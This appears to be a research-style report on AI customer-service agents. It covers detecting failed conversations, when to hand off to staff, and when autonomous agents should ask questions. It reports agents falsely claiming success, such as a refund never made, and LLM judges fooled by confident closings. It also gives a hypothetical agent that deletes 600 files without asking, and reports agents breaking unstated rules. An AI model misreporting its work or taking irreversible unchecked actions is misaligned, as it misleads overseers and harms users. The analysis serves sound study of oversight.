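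Walker and colleagues also trained a separate program to judge whether the system had understood each turn. If its judgements had been perfect, accuracy after two exchanges would have risen to 85.7%. But they argue that one misunderstood turn isn't enough to justify a transfer, because the system often recovers from a single error. This fits the evidence that most repairs in human conversation succeed quickly.

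The predictor flagged 64% of the calls in which the customer hung up and 59% of those that staff took over, but only 31% of those in which the system did the wrong task. In one call of this last kind, the customer asks how much is owing on a bill. The system takes this as a request to charge a call to another number, and asks for that number and then for the number to call. The customer supplies both, and the system says thank you.

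Wrong-task calls were fairly rare, so Walker and colleagues suspected that the program had been trained on too few of them. They trained another version on equal numbers of successful and wrong-task calls. It caught 79% of the wrong-task calls, and they concluded that these calls aren't inherently harder to predict. But it also flagged 39% of the successful calls, up from 6%. At those rates, the new version would have caught about 85 of the 108 wrong-task calls in the original test set and falsely flagged about 226 of the 582 successful ones.

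### Marking the moment for a handoff

A system that predicts a call will fail must still decide when to transfer it. In *Time to Transfer*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2020) addressed this with a task they called machine-human chatting handoff. A model labels each utterance, whether by the customer or the chatbot, as "transferable" if the conversation should go to a person at that point and "normal" if it needn't.

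The dataset contains 7,500 Chinese chats about clothing and make-up from Taobao, a large shopping site, with about ten utterances in each. Experts marked an utterance as transferable if the customer asked for a human agent, expressed negative emotion or got an unsatisfactory answer, and could also do so if the customer or the chatbot repeated itself. No human agent joined these chats, so one chat could have several transferable utterances.

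In one example, a customer asks how to get a "buy one get one free" offer, and the chatbot replies with a long text about the shop's promotions. The experts marked that reply as transferable. They also marked the point two utterances later where the customer doesn't understand how to place an order, and the point at the end where the customer asks if any human is there.

The model, called DAMI, processes each utterance in three steps:

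1. It represents the utterance by its words and by signs of difficulty, such as length and rare words, and adds a score for emotion.
2. It compares the utterance with every earlier one. A close match may mean that the customer is asking the same thing again or that the chatbot is repeating itself.
3. It combines the result with a running summary of the conversation so far and chooses a label.

DAMI judges each utterance without using later ones, so it could run during a live chat. In the promotion example, it found all three transferable utterances and raised one false alarm. A strong rival model missed the first two transferable utterances and raised its first alarm one utterance after the second.

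F1 counts an alarm one utterance early as wrong, although the customer would hardly mind. Liu and colleagues therefore proposed a measure called Golden Transfer within Tolerance. If an alarm is *d* utterances away from the nearest correct point, and the tolerance is *T*, the alarm scores exp(−*d*²/(2*T*²)). An exact hit scores 1. An alarm one utterance away scores 0.61 with a tolerance of 1, 0.88 with 2 and 0.95 with 3. An extra setting can penalize late alarms more than early ones, or the reverse. The score for a chat is the average over its alarms. A chat that needs no handoff scores 1 if the model raises no alarm and 0 if it raises any.

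But this measure averages only over the alarms that the model raised, so missed points don't lower the score as long as there is at least one alarm. In the promotion example, a model that waited until the customer asked for a human would get a perfect score, even though its alarm came five utterances after the first correct point. A company that cares about delay should also measure the distance from the first transferable utterance to the first alarm.

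| Model and chats | F1 | Tolerance 1 | Tolerance 2 | Tolerance 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAMI, clothing | 67.2 | 72.8 | 81.3 | 85.5 |
| Best rival on each measure, clothing | 61.8 | 66.4 | 76.3 | 81.1 |
| DAMI, make-up | 69.3 | 71.8 | 79.6 | 84.1 |
| Best rival on each measure, make-up | 62.1 | 67.8 | 77.0 | 81.8 |

Removing the comparison with earlier utterances lowered F1 more than removing the emotion score did. For clothing, the drops were 3.5 and 1.1 points respectively. Repetition was evidently a better guide than emotion, but the experts' instructions mentioned repetition, so the result partly reflects those instructions.

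More than nine in ten of these chats contained a transferable utterance, a rate no working helpline would tolerate. In *A Role-Selected Sharing Network for Joint Machine-Human Chatting Handoff*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2021) labelled longer chats with customer ratings. They marked about 7% of the utterances as transferable, compared with 19% in the earlier data.

Chats whose transferable utterances came later tended to get lower ratings. This doesn't prove that an earlier transfer would have pleased the customer, because someone who is still complaining at the end will produce both a late label and a low rating. Neither study transferred anybody, so the labels show where experts thought a person should step in, but we don't know whether that would have helped.

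### How many alarms are right

How often a detector's alarms are right depends as much on the share of conversations that are failing as on the quality of the detector. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 conversations are failing, and that a detector catches 80% of these and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. It raises 80 true alarms and 90 false ones, so fewer than half of its alarms are right.

The table applies the same imaginary detector to other mixes.

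| Failing conversations in 1,000 | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 400 | 50 | 89% |
| 300 | 240 | 70 | 77% |
| 100 | 80 | 90 | 47% |
| 20 | 16 | 98 | 14% |

The top row resembles a test on evenly balanced data, such as the one in *Mm, Wat?*, and the second row is close to the mix in the AT&T calls. If a company improves its agent until only 20 conversations in 1,000 fail, six out of seven alarms will be false, even though the detector is no worse than before. Staff may then stop paying attention to the alarms.

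False alarms add up when a system checks every turn. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of turns will wrongly flag nearly 10% of ten-turn conversations, if its errors are independent. Whether 47% is good enough depends on how much harm false alarms and missed failures do.

### Language models as monitors

*Helping Customers in Distress* (2026) describes a language-model agent that questions customers and routes their cases. Its handoff precision and recall were both above 90%. A separate automated evaluation agreed with human ratings 76% to 92% of the time on objective criteria, but only about 60% on empathy and frustration. A company that hands off whenever a model detects frustration is therefore relying on one of the model's weaker judgements.

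*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026), a study of Alibaba's customer service, gives examples of disagreements between the model and human raters. Some customers asked about failed "red envelopes", a kind of promotion. The raters knew from experience that people who ask about this are usually a little annoyed, even if they don't show it. In another case, where the log was missing the customer's screenshot and one of the replies, the model and the rater disagreed about how proactive the service had been.

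A monitor also has to handle agents that report success when they have failed. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, calls this "false success". For example, an airline agent tells a customer that a refund has gone through, but the database contains no refund. Advani examined 9,876 simulated service conversations by models from eight families, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The agents failed in 1,730 of them, and 616 of those failures (36%) were false successes. The share ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which tended to write in its reasoning that the action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

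Advani then asked five language models to judge whether the agent had completed the task. Each judge was scored on the chance that it would rate a random false success as more suspicious than a random real one, where 0.5 is guesswork. No judge scored above 0.65 under any instructions, and giving the judges the full task specification didn't help. They seem to have treated a confident closing message as evidence of completion, but false successes contain one too.

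A much simpler detector, which counts words and word pairs, reached 0.83 on tasks it hadn't seen. When it flagged the most suspicious 10% of conversations, it found 72% of the false successes, and half of the conversations it flagged were false successes. Advani contrasts that 72% with 13% for the best judge, but the comparison is unfair because false successes were much more common in the judge's test. The precision and recall figures imply that they made up about 45% of conversations there, and about 7% in the detector's test. At 45%, even a perfect judge that flagged only 10% of conversations would catch less than a quarter of the false successes. The gap between 0.83 and 0.65 is the better comparison, because it doesn't depend on how common false successes are.

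The simple detector did worse when Advani trained it on airline conversations and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse, and it needed 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind to recover. The judges included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and newer models may do better.

Comparing the agent's claim with the record is safer than judging its tone. *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (2026) partly takes this approach in its instructions for a language-model judge. The judge must flag any agent that claims to have done something without a successful tool call (a recorded action in another system) to support the claim. It also counts a correct transfer to a person as a separate outcome, not a failure. Otherwise, an agent that correctly handed off would look worse than one that falsely claimed success.

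### Why silent misunderstandings escape

Detectors learn from labelled examples, and most of the labels above depend on trouble that somebody could see. If the dental agent books the wrong Friday without naming the date, and the caller says "thank you", an annotator reading the transcript will mark the call as a success. The detector then learns to classify similar calls as successes, and more data of the same kind will only reinforce the error. Even with correct labels, AT&T's wrong-task calls went undetected more often than the others, because the callers cooperated to the end.

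Comparing the agent's claims with the record doesn't catch this error either. The record can show that an agent claimed a booking it never made, but here the agent did make the booking, and only the caller knows that the date is wrong.

Abbaschian counts a difference in meaning as a misunderstanding only if it affects what people do enough to matter. This suggests looking for signs of misunderstanding in what happens after the conversation. The caller may ring again, change the booking or turn up on the wrong day. In other services, a customer may return to the same problem through another channel, or staff may reverse a payment.

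A company can use such outcomes to correct its labels. If a booking changes within a day or two, the original call is worth reviewing, and if it was a misunderstanding, the company can label it as a failure in the training data. Outcomes also help estimate how many failures a detector misses. In the illustration with 100 failing conversations, 830 conversations raise no alarm, and 20 of those are failures. A reviewer who read 100 of the 830 at random would come across two or three failures, and might not recognize them from the transcript. The reviewer should find more by starting with conversations that led to a repeat contact or a reversal.

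Outcome data are noisy because people also change appointments when their plans change, and call back with new questions. Customers who give up don't contact the company again, so it still needs to ask some customers directly whether they got what they wanted. These uses of outcome data are design inferences, since none of the studies above trained a detector on repeat contacts or reversals.

Outcomes also become known too late to help the call that produced them. The system can read the date back during the call, and a caller who objects gives even a simple detector a signal to pick up. In Advani's telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could independently check the state of things, false successes were only 3% of failures, compared with 45% in the airline tasks and 47% in the shop tasks. Only the telecom tasks allowed this check, and they also differed from the others in other ways.

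## When should an agent hand off instead of trying again?

An agent should hand off when another attempt at repair would probably take more time and effort than it saves. That depends first on what has gone wrong. A caller who missed a word on a noisy line probably just needs to hear it again. But if a caller wants a refund that the agent can't authorize, rewording the refusal won't solve the problem.

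### What another attempt can fix

The table is a design inference that sorts trouble by what could fix it. Recordings of people repairing their talk support the first three rows, while the last three cover problems that speaking more clearly can't solve on its own.

| Trouble | Example | Can another repair attempt help? | Fitting response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not heard | A passing lorry drowns out the date | Usually | Ask for the missing part only; if the line stays bad, offer text or a call back |
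| Not understood | "What do you mean by 'pending'?" | Yes, if the agent changes its approach | Rephrase, offer choices, or say what prompted the question |
| Wrong idea of what the person is doing | The agent treats a complaint about a fee as a question about fees | Sometimes, if the agent drops its assumption | State the assumption and ask; hand off if the caller rejects the new reading too |
| No authority or ability | The refund is above the agent's limit | No | Say so, and hand off at once to someone who can do it |
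| Lost trust | "You told me that yesterday and it wasn't true" | Seldom, because the caller doubts the agent's word | Show the record if there is one, and offer a person |
| Danger to someone | A caller ordering a repeat prescription mentions chest pain | The agent shouldn't spend time finding out | Connect the emergency services or give their number immediately |

When the agent has misunderstood what a caller is doing, a handoff helps only if the person taking over is willing to start from what the caller says. In the Dallas call, the transfer made things worse because the captain took the same view of the call as the nurse.

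An ordinary handoff may be the wrong response when a caller is in danger. Someone with chest pain, for example, shouldn't wait in a queue behind people with billing questions.

Lost trust is harder to judge. Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025), in *Who's Sorry Now*, compare rote, empathic and explanatory apologies from chatbots. An explanation is probably the most useful of these to a caller who doubts the agent, provided the caller can check it. (A customer who simply asks for a person is a separate case, whatever the trouble is.)

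An agent often can't tell from the caller's words which row applies, since a caller may say "Sorry?" after a noise or a baffling question. Alloatti, Di Caro and Bosca (2021) point out in *Conversation Analysis, Repair Sequences and Human Computer Interaction* that most conversation analysts see no clear connection between the source of a problem and the type of repair. The agent therefore has to start with its best guess and revise it if the first response doesn't help, as the host did in the driving-school call. A lack of authority is easier to recognize, because the agent can check its own refund limit without interpreting the caller.

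Alloatti and colleagues also propose that the response should depend on the user. They argue that a clarifying question may only confuse someone who knows little about the subject or about chatbots, and that repair may not be worth trying with some users. This is sensible in principle, but they would identify such users partly by typing errors and polite greetings, which seem poor reasons not to try repair.

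One experimental result counts against matching the response to the type of error. Braggaar, Verhagen and colleagues (2023), in *Conversational repair strategies to cope with errors and breakdowns*, showed 150 people screenshots of invented chats with a customer service chatbot. The customer had given too much information, given too little, or asked something outside the chatbot's range. The chatbot then asked the customer to rephrase, offered options, or handed off to a person. Participants' ratings did not show that the best response depended on the type of error.

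However, every chat ended with the customer's request resolved, even when the question was supposed to be one the chatbot couldn't answer. The main reason to match the response to the trouble is that some responses won't work, and the experiment left that out. In written comments, participants did say they would rather have a person for complex questions.

Braggaar and colleagues also summarize earlier work by Reinkemeier and Gnewuch, who sorted the messages that led to breakdowns in an insurance chatbot. Some were long-winded or too brief, and some contained typing errors or unknown words. A customer can fix all of these problems by rephrasing. Others were detailed queries that often fell outside what the chatbot covered, and rephrasing those is unlikely to help.

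### The cost of one more attempt

When another attempt might help, the agent still has to decide whether it is worth making. Suppose the attempt causes a loss *c* and a handoff causes a loss *H*, which includes the customer's wait and the staff member's time. The attempt succeeds with probability *p*. With probability *q* it only seems to succeed, and the hidden failure later causes a loss *D*, as when the agent books the wrong Friday and the patient turns up on the wrong day. Otherwise the attempt visibly fails, and the agent hands off.

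Handing off now costs *H*. Trying once more, and handing off if that visibly fails, costs on average

*c* + *qD* + (1 − *p* − *q*)*H*.

The attempt is worth making if this is less than *H*, which simplifies to

*c* + *qD* < (*p* + *q*)*H*.

The left side is the expected loss from the attempt, including the loss from a hidden failure. The right side is the expected saving on handoffs. It includes *q* because an attempt that only seems to succeed also avoids a handoff, at least for now.

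Suppose *H* is 10 and *c* is 1, in units such as minutes of somebody's time, and the chance of success falls from 0.6 on the first attempt to 0.3 on the second and 0.08 on the third. The table compares the saving with the cost, first with no false successes and then with *q* = 0.05 and *D* = 100.

| Attempt | *p* | No false successes | 5% false successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.6 | Saves 6, costs 1: try | Saves 6.5, costs 6: try |
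| Second | 0.3 | Saves 3, costs 1: try | Saves 3.5, costs 6: hand off |
| Third | 0.08 | Saves 0.8, costs 1: hand off | Saves 1.3, costs 6: hand off |

The agent tries twice before handing off if there are no false successes, but only once if there is a 5% chance of a costly false success.

Rearranging the formula gives the chance of success at which retrying and handing off are equally good: (*c* + *qD*)/*H* − *q*. In the example, this is 10% with no false successes and 55% when *q* is 5%. Each percentage point of *q* adds nine points, so a small risk of hidden failure matters much more here than the cost of the attempt. A *q* of 5% is plausible. In Advani's simulations of customer service, about 6% of conversations ended with the agent falsely reporting success, though that is a rate per conversation, not per attempt.

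A quick check can therefore help a lot. Suppose that reading the booking back raises the cost of an attempt, *c*, from 1 to 1.5, but turns four out of five false successes into visible failures. Then *q* falls to 0.01, and *c* + *qD* falls from 6 to 2.5. Two attempts are worthwhile again, and the average cost of the exchange drops from 9.5 to about 6.2.

The answer also depends on whose costs the company counts. Suppose it ignores *D* because the customer bears the damage. The third attempt now costs 1 and saves 1.3, so it is worth making under the formula, although it wasn't when there were no false successes. The company would be trying a third time only because some failures are mistaken for successes. The containment rate also counts these failures as successes.

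The customer's time and patience belong in *c* for a similar reason. Another attempt costs the company almost nothing in computing, so an agent that counted only the company's costs would keep trying long after the customer had lost patience.

### Why the agent can look one step ahead

The formula compares handing off now with making one more attempt. In principle, an attempt that isn't worth making on its own could still be worth making because it could lead to further attempts. This can't happen when *p* keeps falling and the other quantities stay the same.

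Once another attempt is no longer worthwhile, the agent may as well hand off at once. In any plan that continues past that point, the last attempt has an even lower chance of success, so the agent improves the plan by handing off instead of making that attempt. The same argument then applies to the attempt before it, and so on until no attempts remain.

A falling *p* is plausible because an agent normally tries its best idea first, and the easy cases drop out as it solves them. In the chatbot logs that Shaikh and colleagues studied, users were more likely to signal trouble if they had just done so, which fits a falling *p*.

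A clarifying question can break the pattern. Suppose that asking "Which account do you mean?" costs 1 and solves nothing in itself, but gives the next attempt, which also costs 1, an 80% chance of success. An agent that considered only the next step would hand off at a cost of 10, because the question alone saves nothing. If it asked the question, made the attempt, and handed off only if that failed, the average cost would be 4. The agent can avoid this mistake by treating the question and the attempt that uses its answer as a single attempt, with a cost of 2 and a success rate of 80%.

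### How the queue changes the answer

*H* varies with how long the customer would have to wait for a person. Paek and Horvitz (2004), in *Optimizing Automated Call Routing by Integrating Spoken Dialog Models with Queuing Models*, accounted for this wait by combining a model of the automated conversation with a model of the queue for operators. The same conversation might then go to an operator when the queue is short but stay with the machine when it is long.

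In the illustration above, changing only *H* gives these results:

| Cost of a handoff | Attempts worth making, no false successes | Attempts worth making, 5% false successes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 0 |
| 10 | 2 | 1 |
| 20 | 3 | 2 |

If the cost of a handoff doubles, one more attempt is worth making in either case. But when the risk of a false success is high and staff are readily available, the agent should hand off without trying.

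Researchers in operations management study the same choice as a gatekeeper problem, in which a front-line worker, the gatekeeper, can try to solve a customer's problem or refer it to a specialist. *Gatekeepers and Referrals in Services* (Shumsky and Pinker, 2003) models a gatekeeper who first diagnoses the problem and is less likely to solve it the more complex it is. The firm wants the referral rate that gives the best result given what gatekeepers and specialists cost. For an AI agent, *p* can be too low to justify even a first attempt. If an agent seldom solves disputes over a deceased relative's account, for example, it should hand them off without trying.

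Dada, Hathaway and Kagan (2026), in *Customer Service Operations*, model a worker who goes through a list of possible solutions. After each failure, the worker can try the next one or transfer the customer, with or without an introduction. The best choice depends on how many solutions the worker has already tried, how many customers are waiting for the worker, and whether a specialist is free.

Unlike this worker, an AI agent can talk to practically any number of customers at once, so nobody is waiting for it to finish. Human gatekeepers do feel that pressure. In the maternity unit studied in *Gatekeepers at work*, midwives referred patients to specialists at a higher rate when they had more patients each. An agent isn't under that pressure, so its designers have to give it another reason to hand off difficult cases.

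Dada and colleagues also used their model to examine what happens when a firm adds a chatbot. In some of their numerical examples, which are hypothetical and don't record what real firms have done, the firm didn't cut its staff. It changed the rules for when staff should transfer a customer, and service improved.

### How staff decide when to transfer

The best evidence on how people make this decision comes from *The Gatekeeper's Dilemma* (Hathaway, Kagan and Dada, 2021), which reports an online experiment where participants played a call-centre worker with limited time. A first attempt at each request took 10 units of time and had a 50% chance of success. If it failed, the participant could transfer the request and start the next one, or make a second attempt that was certain to work but took longer. Each solved request earned 100 points. Some participants could transfer requests without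 penalty, while others lost 10 points per transfer.

When transfers carried no penalty, transferring and continuing earned points at the same rate if the second attempt took 20 units. A participant who always transferred would earn 50 points every 10 units on average, while one who always continued would earn 100 points every 20 units. With the penalty, the break-even point rose to about 24 units.

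| Second attempt takes | Most profitable choice | Transferred when free | Transferred with a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 units | Continue | 36% | 26% |
| 30 units | Transfer | 68% | 55% |

Participants mostly changed their decisions in the right direction, but not consistently. They correctly transferred less when doing so lost them points, but they overreacted to the penalty. Even when transferring and continuing were equally rewarding, the penalty reduced the transfer rate by about 14 percentage points. This overreaction nearly disappeared in a version where transferring was clearly the better choice. In a second experiment, participants correctly transferred more often when other customers were waiting, and they showed no systematic bias.

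The participants were 273 online workers playing for small sums, so the exact figures may not carry over to call centres. But the research began with a real call centre at a US bank, which found that some of its staff transferred 4% of calls about access to online banking, while others transferred 37%. In April 2018, the bank introduced a scorecard that linked transfers to bonuses and shifts. It was meant to discourage transfers of quick problems and encourage transfers of slow ones. The median transfer rate fell from 13.6% in the six months before the change to 8.9% in the six months after. The drop shows that staff responded, but not that they transferred the right calls, and there was no comparison group.

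A target for the containment rate works like a penalty on transfers. We don't know whether an AI agent would overreact to it as people did. But managers choose the target and adjust the agent until it meets the target, and they may well give too much weight to avoiding transfers because those appear on a report every week. Estimating *p*, *q* and *D* for common types of request would at least make them consider the other consequences.

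### Handing off after two or three failures

Many designers avoid these estimates by using a fixed rule, such as handing off after two or three failed attempts. How well this works depends mostly on the risk of false successes. The table gives the average cost of different plans in the earlier illustration.

| Plan | No false successes | 5% false successes |
|---|---|---|
| Hand off at once | 10.0 | 10.0 |
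| Try once, then hand off | 5.0 | 9.5 |
| Try up to twice, then hand off | 4.2 | 10.4 |
| Try up to three times, then hand off | 4.3 | 11.4 |

When there are no false successes, a limit of two is best and a limit of three is almost as good. A company that handles simple, low-risk requests would gain little from a more sophisticated rule. If false successes do occur, both limits do worse than handing off immediately.

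The rule does worst when the agent can't do what the customer wants. Suppose that *p* is zero because the refund is above the agent's limit, but each attempt still carries a 5% chance that the agent will wrongly say it has paid. A limit of three attempts then costs 25.7 on average, compared with 10 for an immediate handoff. Two or three attempts are also usually too many when the problem is lost trust or danger.

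The rule also miscounts. It counts only visible failures, so a false success never brings the agent closer to a handoff. It may treat three quick, successful repairs of three different words as a sign that the conversation is failing. The count usually restarts with each new session, so it misses users who give up and ask again in a new chat.

A better simple rule would limit the number of failed attempts at the same problem, including attempts in earlier sessions. The limit would be two if a mistake would be obvious and easy to fix, one if it could be hidden and hard to fix, and zero if the agent lacks the authority, someone is in danger, or the customer no longer believes the agent. Staff could still predict what the agent will do and check afterwards whether it did, which are the main advantages of a fixed rule. The limits are a judgement based on the illustration and haven't been tested.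 They also assume that the agent notices when an attempt has failed, which detectors do imperfectly.

### What users prefer

In Ashktorab, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *Resilient Chatbots*, users favoured a handoff mainly when trying again hadn't worked. The researchers showed 203 people pairs of invented chats and asked which they preferred. In one, a bank customer wants to add a daughter to a credit card, and the chatbot thinks the customer wants to add a card. It then responds in one of eight ways:

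- carrying on with its best guess
- asking the customer to rephrase
- asking the customer to confirm its guess
- offering a list of options
- handing off to a person
- explaining its mistake, in three different ways (for instance, by highlighting the words it didn't know).

In half of the chats the chatbot understood the customer's next message, and in the other half it failed again.

Participants clearly preferred the list of options overall. Handing off came last when the customer's second message solved the problem, and second when it didn't. One participant said that referring the customer to a person immediately "defeats the purpose of the bot". Another liked the options because they ended the conversation sooner "instead of stringing me along".

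The participants knew how each chat ended before they chose, but an agent has to decide without knowing, so this result doesn't support trying once and then handing off. The more useful finding is that users don't object to a handoff unless it turns out to be unnecessary. Participants also gave the request to confirm a guess a low ranking, but the guess in this scenario was wrong, so the ranking isn't evidence against understanding checks.

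Braggaar and colleagues found more support for handing off. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the company 5.6 on average when its chatbot handed off, 5.1 when it offered options and 4.8 when it asked them to rephrase. Trust followed the same order, but that effect disappeared once the researchers controlled for age. Satisfaction hardly differed. When participants ranked the three responses, 42% put options first and 41% put the handoff first. They complained that rephrasing could go on forever and that waiting for a person could be slow.

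The same researchers also examined 100 real conversations from 2021 with a public transport company's chatbot. Communication broke down in 69 of them. Of the 117 attempts at repair, 57 were handoffs or offers of one, 31 were requests to rephrase, and only 8 were lists of options. The chatbot asked users to rephrase, the least popular response, about four times as often as it listed options, one of the two favourites.

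Reviews of the research don't settle which repair strategy is best. Benner, Elshan and colleagues (2021), in *What do you mean?*, sorted the strategies in 31 articles into six types, such as asking the user to rephrase, admitting a limitation and apologizing, and called the research inconclusive. Alghamdi, Halvey and Nicol (2024), in *System and User Strategies to Repair Conversational Breakdowns of Spoken Dialogue Systems*, reviewed 36 papers on voice systems and found that differences in methods and terminology made the results hard to compare. They did not assess how well the strategies worked, but they cite studies in which a combination of strategies did better than one alone. Those studies fit the argument for changing approach after a failure.

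More recent field evidence also supports making better repair attempts. Ulrich Gnewuch and Fabian Reinkemeier tested a strategy in which the customer and the chatbot work out the problem together. They assigned it at random in a field experiment with a major insurance company's chatbot and found that it can resolve more breakdowns and soften their effect on customers. The University of Passau's *New Publication in MISQ on the Design of Chatbot Interactions* describes the experiment, and the full article appeared in MIS Quarterly (2026). In the formula, working together raises *p*, which makes another attempt worthwhile more often. The experiment did not test when a chatbot should stop trying.

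### The case against handing off early

The main objection to early handoff is that staff are scarce. In their work on the timing of handoffs, Liu and colleagues say that an early one may please the customer but worsens the staff shortage, while a late one does the opposite.

An unnecessary handoff also makes other customers wait longer. Suppose that one person answers calls that take six minutes on average, and that calls arrive at random and vary randomly in length. With eight calls an hour, the standard queueing formula gives an average wait of 24 minutes. With nine, it gives 54 minutes, so the extra call makes the other eight callers each wait half an hour longer on average. A larger team would absorb an extra call more easily, but when staff are nearly at capacity, most of the time lost to an unnecessary handoff is still other customers' time, so *H* should include it.

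Early handoff also sends humans problems that the agent could have solved. In the illustration without false successes, handing off at once costs 10, compared with 4.2 for trying twice. A customer with a simple question may wait half an hour for an answer the agent could have given on its second attempt.

These are good reasons not to hand off at the first "Sorry?", but much weaker reasons to keep trying when nothing is likely to change. If the agent has no chance of succeeding, or even of seeming to succeed, the right side of the formula is zero however large *H* is. A customer who needs a refund that only staff can approve will have to wait for staff anyway, and every futile attempt makes the total wait longer.

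Failed attempts can also add to the queue later. A customer who leaves with the wrong booking may ring back, and the second call will probably take longer than the first would have. A company that avoided handoffs this way might find its lines just as busy the following week. None of the studies here measured this effect.

Customers may also avoid the agent altogether if they expect it to fail. In the online experiments in *Deploying Chatbots in Customer Service* (Kagan, Hathaway and Dada), people used better chatbots more, but still chose them less often than they would have if they had only wanted to save time. A major reason was that they disliked starting with a stage that might not solve their problem. Sending hopeless requests straight to staff would spare customers that stage and leave the agent with the requests it can handle.

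When the queue is long and the agent has run out of useful things to try, it can tell the customer how long the wait is and offer a callback. The customer can then do something else while waiting, which makes the handoff less of a burden without another futile attempt.

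## What changes when an agent works alone for long stretches?

An agent that works alone can act on a misunderstanding for hundreds of steps before anyone has a chance to correct it. In conversation, the next reply usually shows how the listener understood the last turn, and the speaker can correct a misunderstanding in a few words. A coding agent, or one that operates a computer, may not reply until it has finished, and by then it has made changes that a verbal correction doesn't undo.

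Suppose the manager of the dental surgery asks an agent to "clean up the X-ray folder" before an inspection, then goes into a meeting. She wants the files renamed and sorted by patient, but the agent takes "clean up" to mean freeing space. It lists 2,000 files, finds 600 that look like older copies of others, deletes them, empties the recycling bin and removes the broken links from a spreadsheet. Then it reports that the folder is clean and has 30% fewer files.

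Every step succeeded, so the agent got no sign that anything was wrong. The computer's responses confirmed only that the files were gone, not whether the manager had wanted this. If the agent had begun by saying "I'll delete the older copies" and waited, she would have objected in seconds. Instead, she first saw evidence of the misunderstanding in the final report. She could still correct it, but by then the agent had deleted 600 files, including some that were earlier X-rays of the same patients rather than copies.

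The agent could have asked whether to delete anything at the start, or after opening a few of the "copies", when it would have seen that the dates differed. The last useful moment to ask was just before the deletion.

### How long an answer stays useful

In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly a clarification loses its value. They took 84 incomplete versions of tasks and supplied the missing information at a fixed point in the work, whether or not the agent had asked. The table shows how often agents succeeded at least once in three tries on tasks that required outside tools. "Goal" means what to produce, and "input" means which data to use.

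| When the information arrived | Goal missing | Input missing |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 57% |
| 10% of the way through | 78% | 46% |
| 30% | 50% | 36% |
| 50% | 44% | 36% |
| 70% | 39% | 32% |
| 90% | 39% | 25% |
| Never | 40% | 33% |

The manager's request left the goal unclear, and that was the gap agents had to fill earliest. But these tasks took only 6 to 20 actions, so "10% of the way through" means after the first action or two. The result is good evidence for settling the goal before starting, but it doesn't show whether step 20 of a 200-step job is still early enough. Some of the groups were also very small.

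In code-repair tasks run by Gulati and colleagues, a missing rule still helped when it arrived 90% of the way through (68% success, compared with 56% without it). Their conclusion that any clarification after the halfway point is worse than none is therefore too strong.

Some gaps only show up during the work, so asking everything at the start doesn't work either. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) hid several pieces of essential information in each of 300 programming and database tasks. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it had only the task description. A sensible order is therefore to look around without changing anything, then ask, then act. Opening a few X-rays would have improved the agent's question without doing any harm.

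### How often agents ask

The largest set of field data comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of its coding agent, Claude Code. The median stretch of uninterrupted work lasted about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and more than twice as often as it did on the simplest tasks. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and less often to clarify a vague request (13%) or get approval before an action (11%). Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%).

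New users interrupted in about 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%. Experienced users also let the agent act without approval more often, in over 40% of sessions compared with roughly 20% for new users. They seem to have switched from checking each step to watching for problems.

Claude itself classified these stops and interruptions. Anthropic also warns that the agent may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments, and counting its questions wouldn't show this.

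Benchmark designers can check the timing of an agent's questions because they know what information is missing from the task. Gulati and colleagues also gave three models 100 sessions each on office tasks with missing information, with a tool for asking the user. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. In the sessions where they asked, GPT-5.2's first question came on average 43% of the way through and Claude Sonnet 4.5's came 50% of the way through, which is late for a question about the goal.

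Trinh and colleagues scored agents' questions directly using Ask-F1, which combines the share of an agent's questions that addressed a real gap in its information with the share of gaps it asked about. An agent that asks 50 questions to resolve four out of five gaps scores only 14.5%. In their April 2026 results, Claude Opus 4.6 did best, completing 24% of the tasks when it had to decide for itself what to ask. Models completed between 67% and 91% when given all the information.

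Newer models do far better. These are some of the scores on Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* leaderboard on 5 December 2026, which appear to be the share of tasks completed in at least one of three tries:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 80% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 77% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 65% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 38% |
| GPT-5.4 | 10% |

Claude Opus 4.6's own score has risen from 24% to 38%, so the testing has probably changed too, but the gap between the older and newer models is too large for that to explain. The agents' instructions also say that a knowledgeable person is available and tell them to ask when they can't find something out. The scores therefore measure what agents can do when encouraged to ask, and don't measure how often they would ask otherwise.

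In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) found that models asked questions much less often. They ran five models, including two versions of GPT-5.6, on 48 tasks with different information removed, for 20,160 runs in total. Each model worked in four harnesses, the software that runs a model and its tools. When information was missing, the models asked a question in only about 9% to 11% of runs in three of the harnesses, and in 27% in the fourth.

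The effect of missing information depended on what was missing. Agents that lacked the goal mostly stayed within the rules but succeeded in only 12.5% of runs, compared with 76.5% when they had all the information. Agents that hadn't been told about a restriction, such as a ban on opening certain files, finished the task in 78% of runs but broke the restriction in 95%, and no run finished the task without breaking it.

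When an agent breaks a rule that nobody gave it, the user has to live with the result, even if failing the agent seems harsh and a new employee might do the same. Asking questions did little to prevent this. Huang and colleagues estimated that if every agent that asked had received full information, success would have risen by 24 percentage points when the goal was missing, but only 3 when the restriction was. An agent missing a restriction has no obvious question to ask, as it would if the goal were missing, so the misunderstanding goes unnoticed.

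### When the agent guesses what to delete

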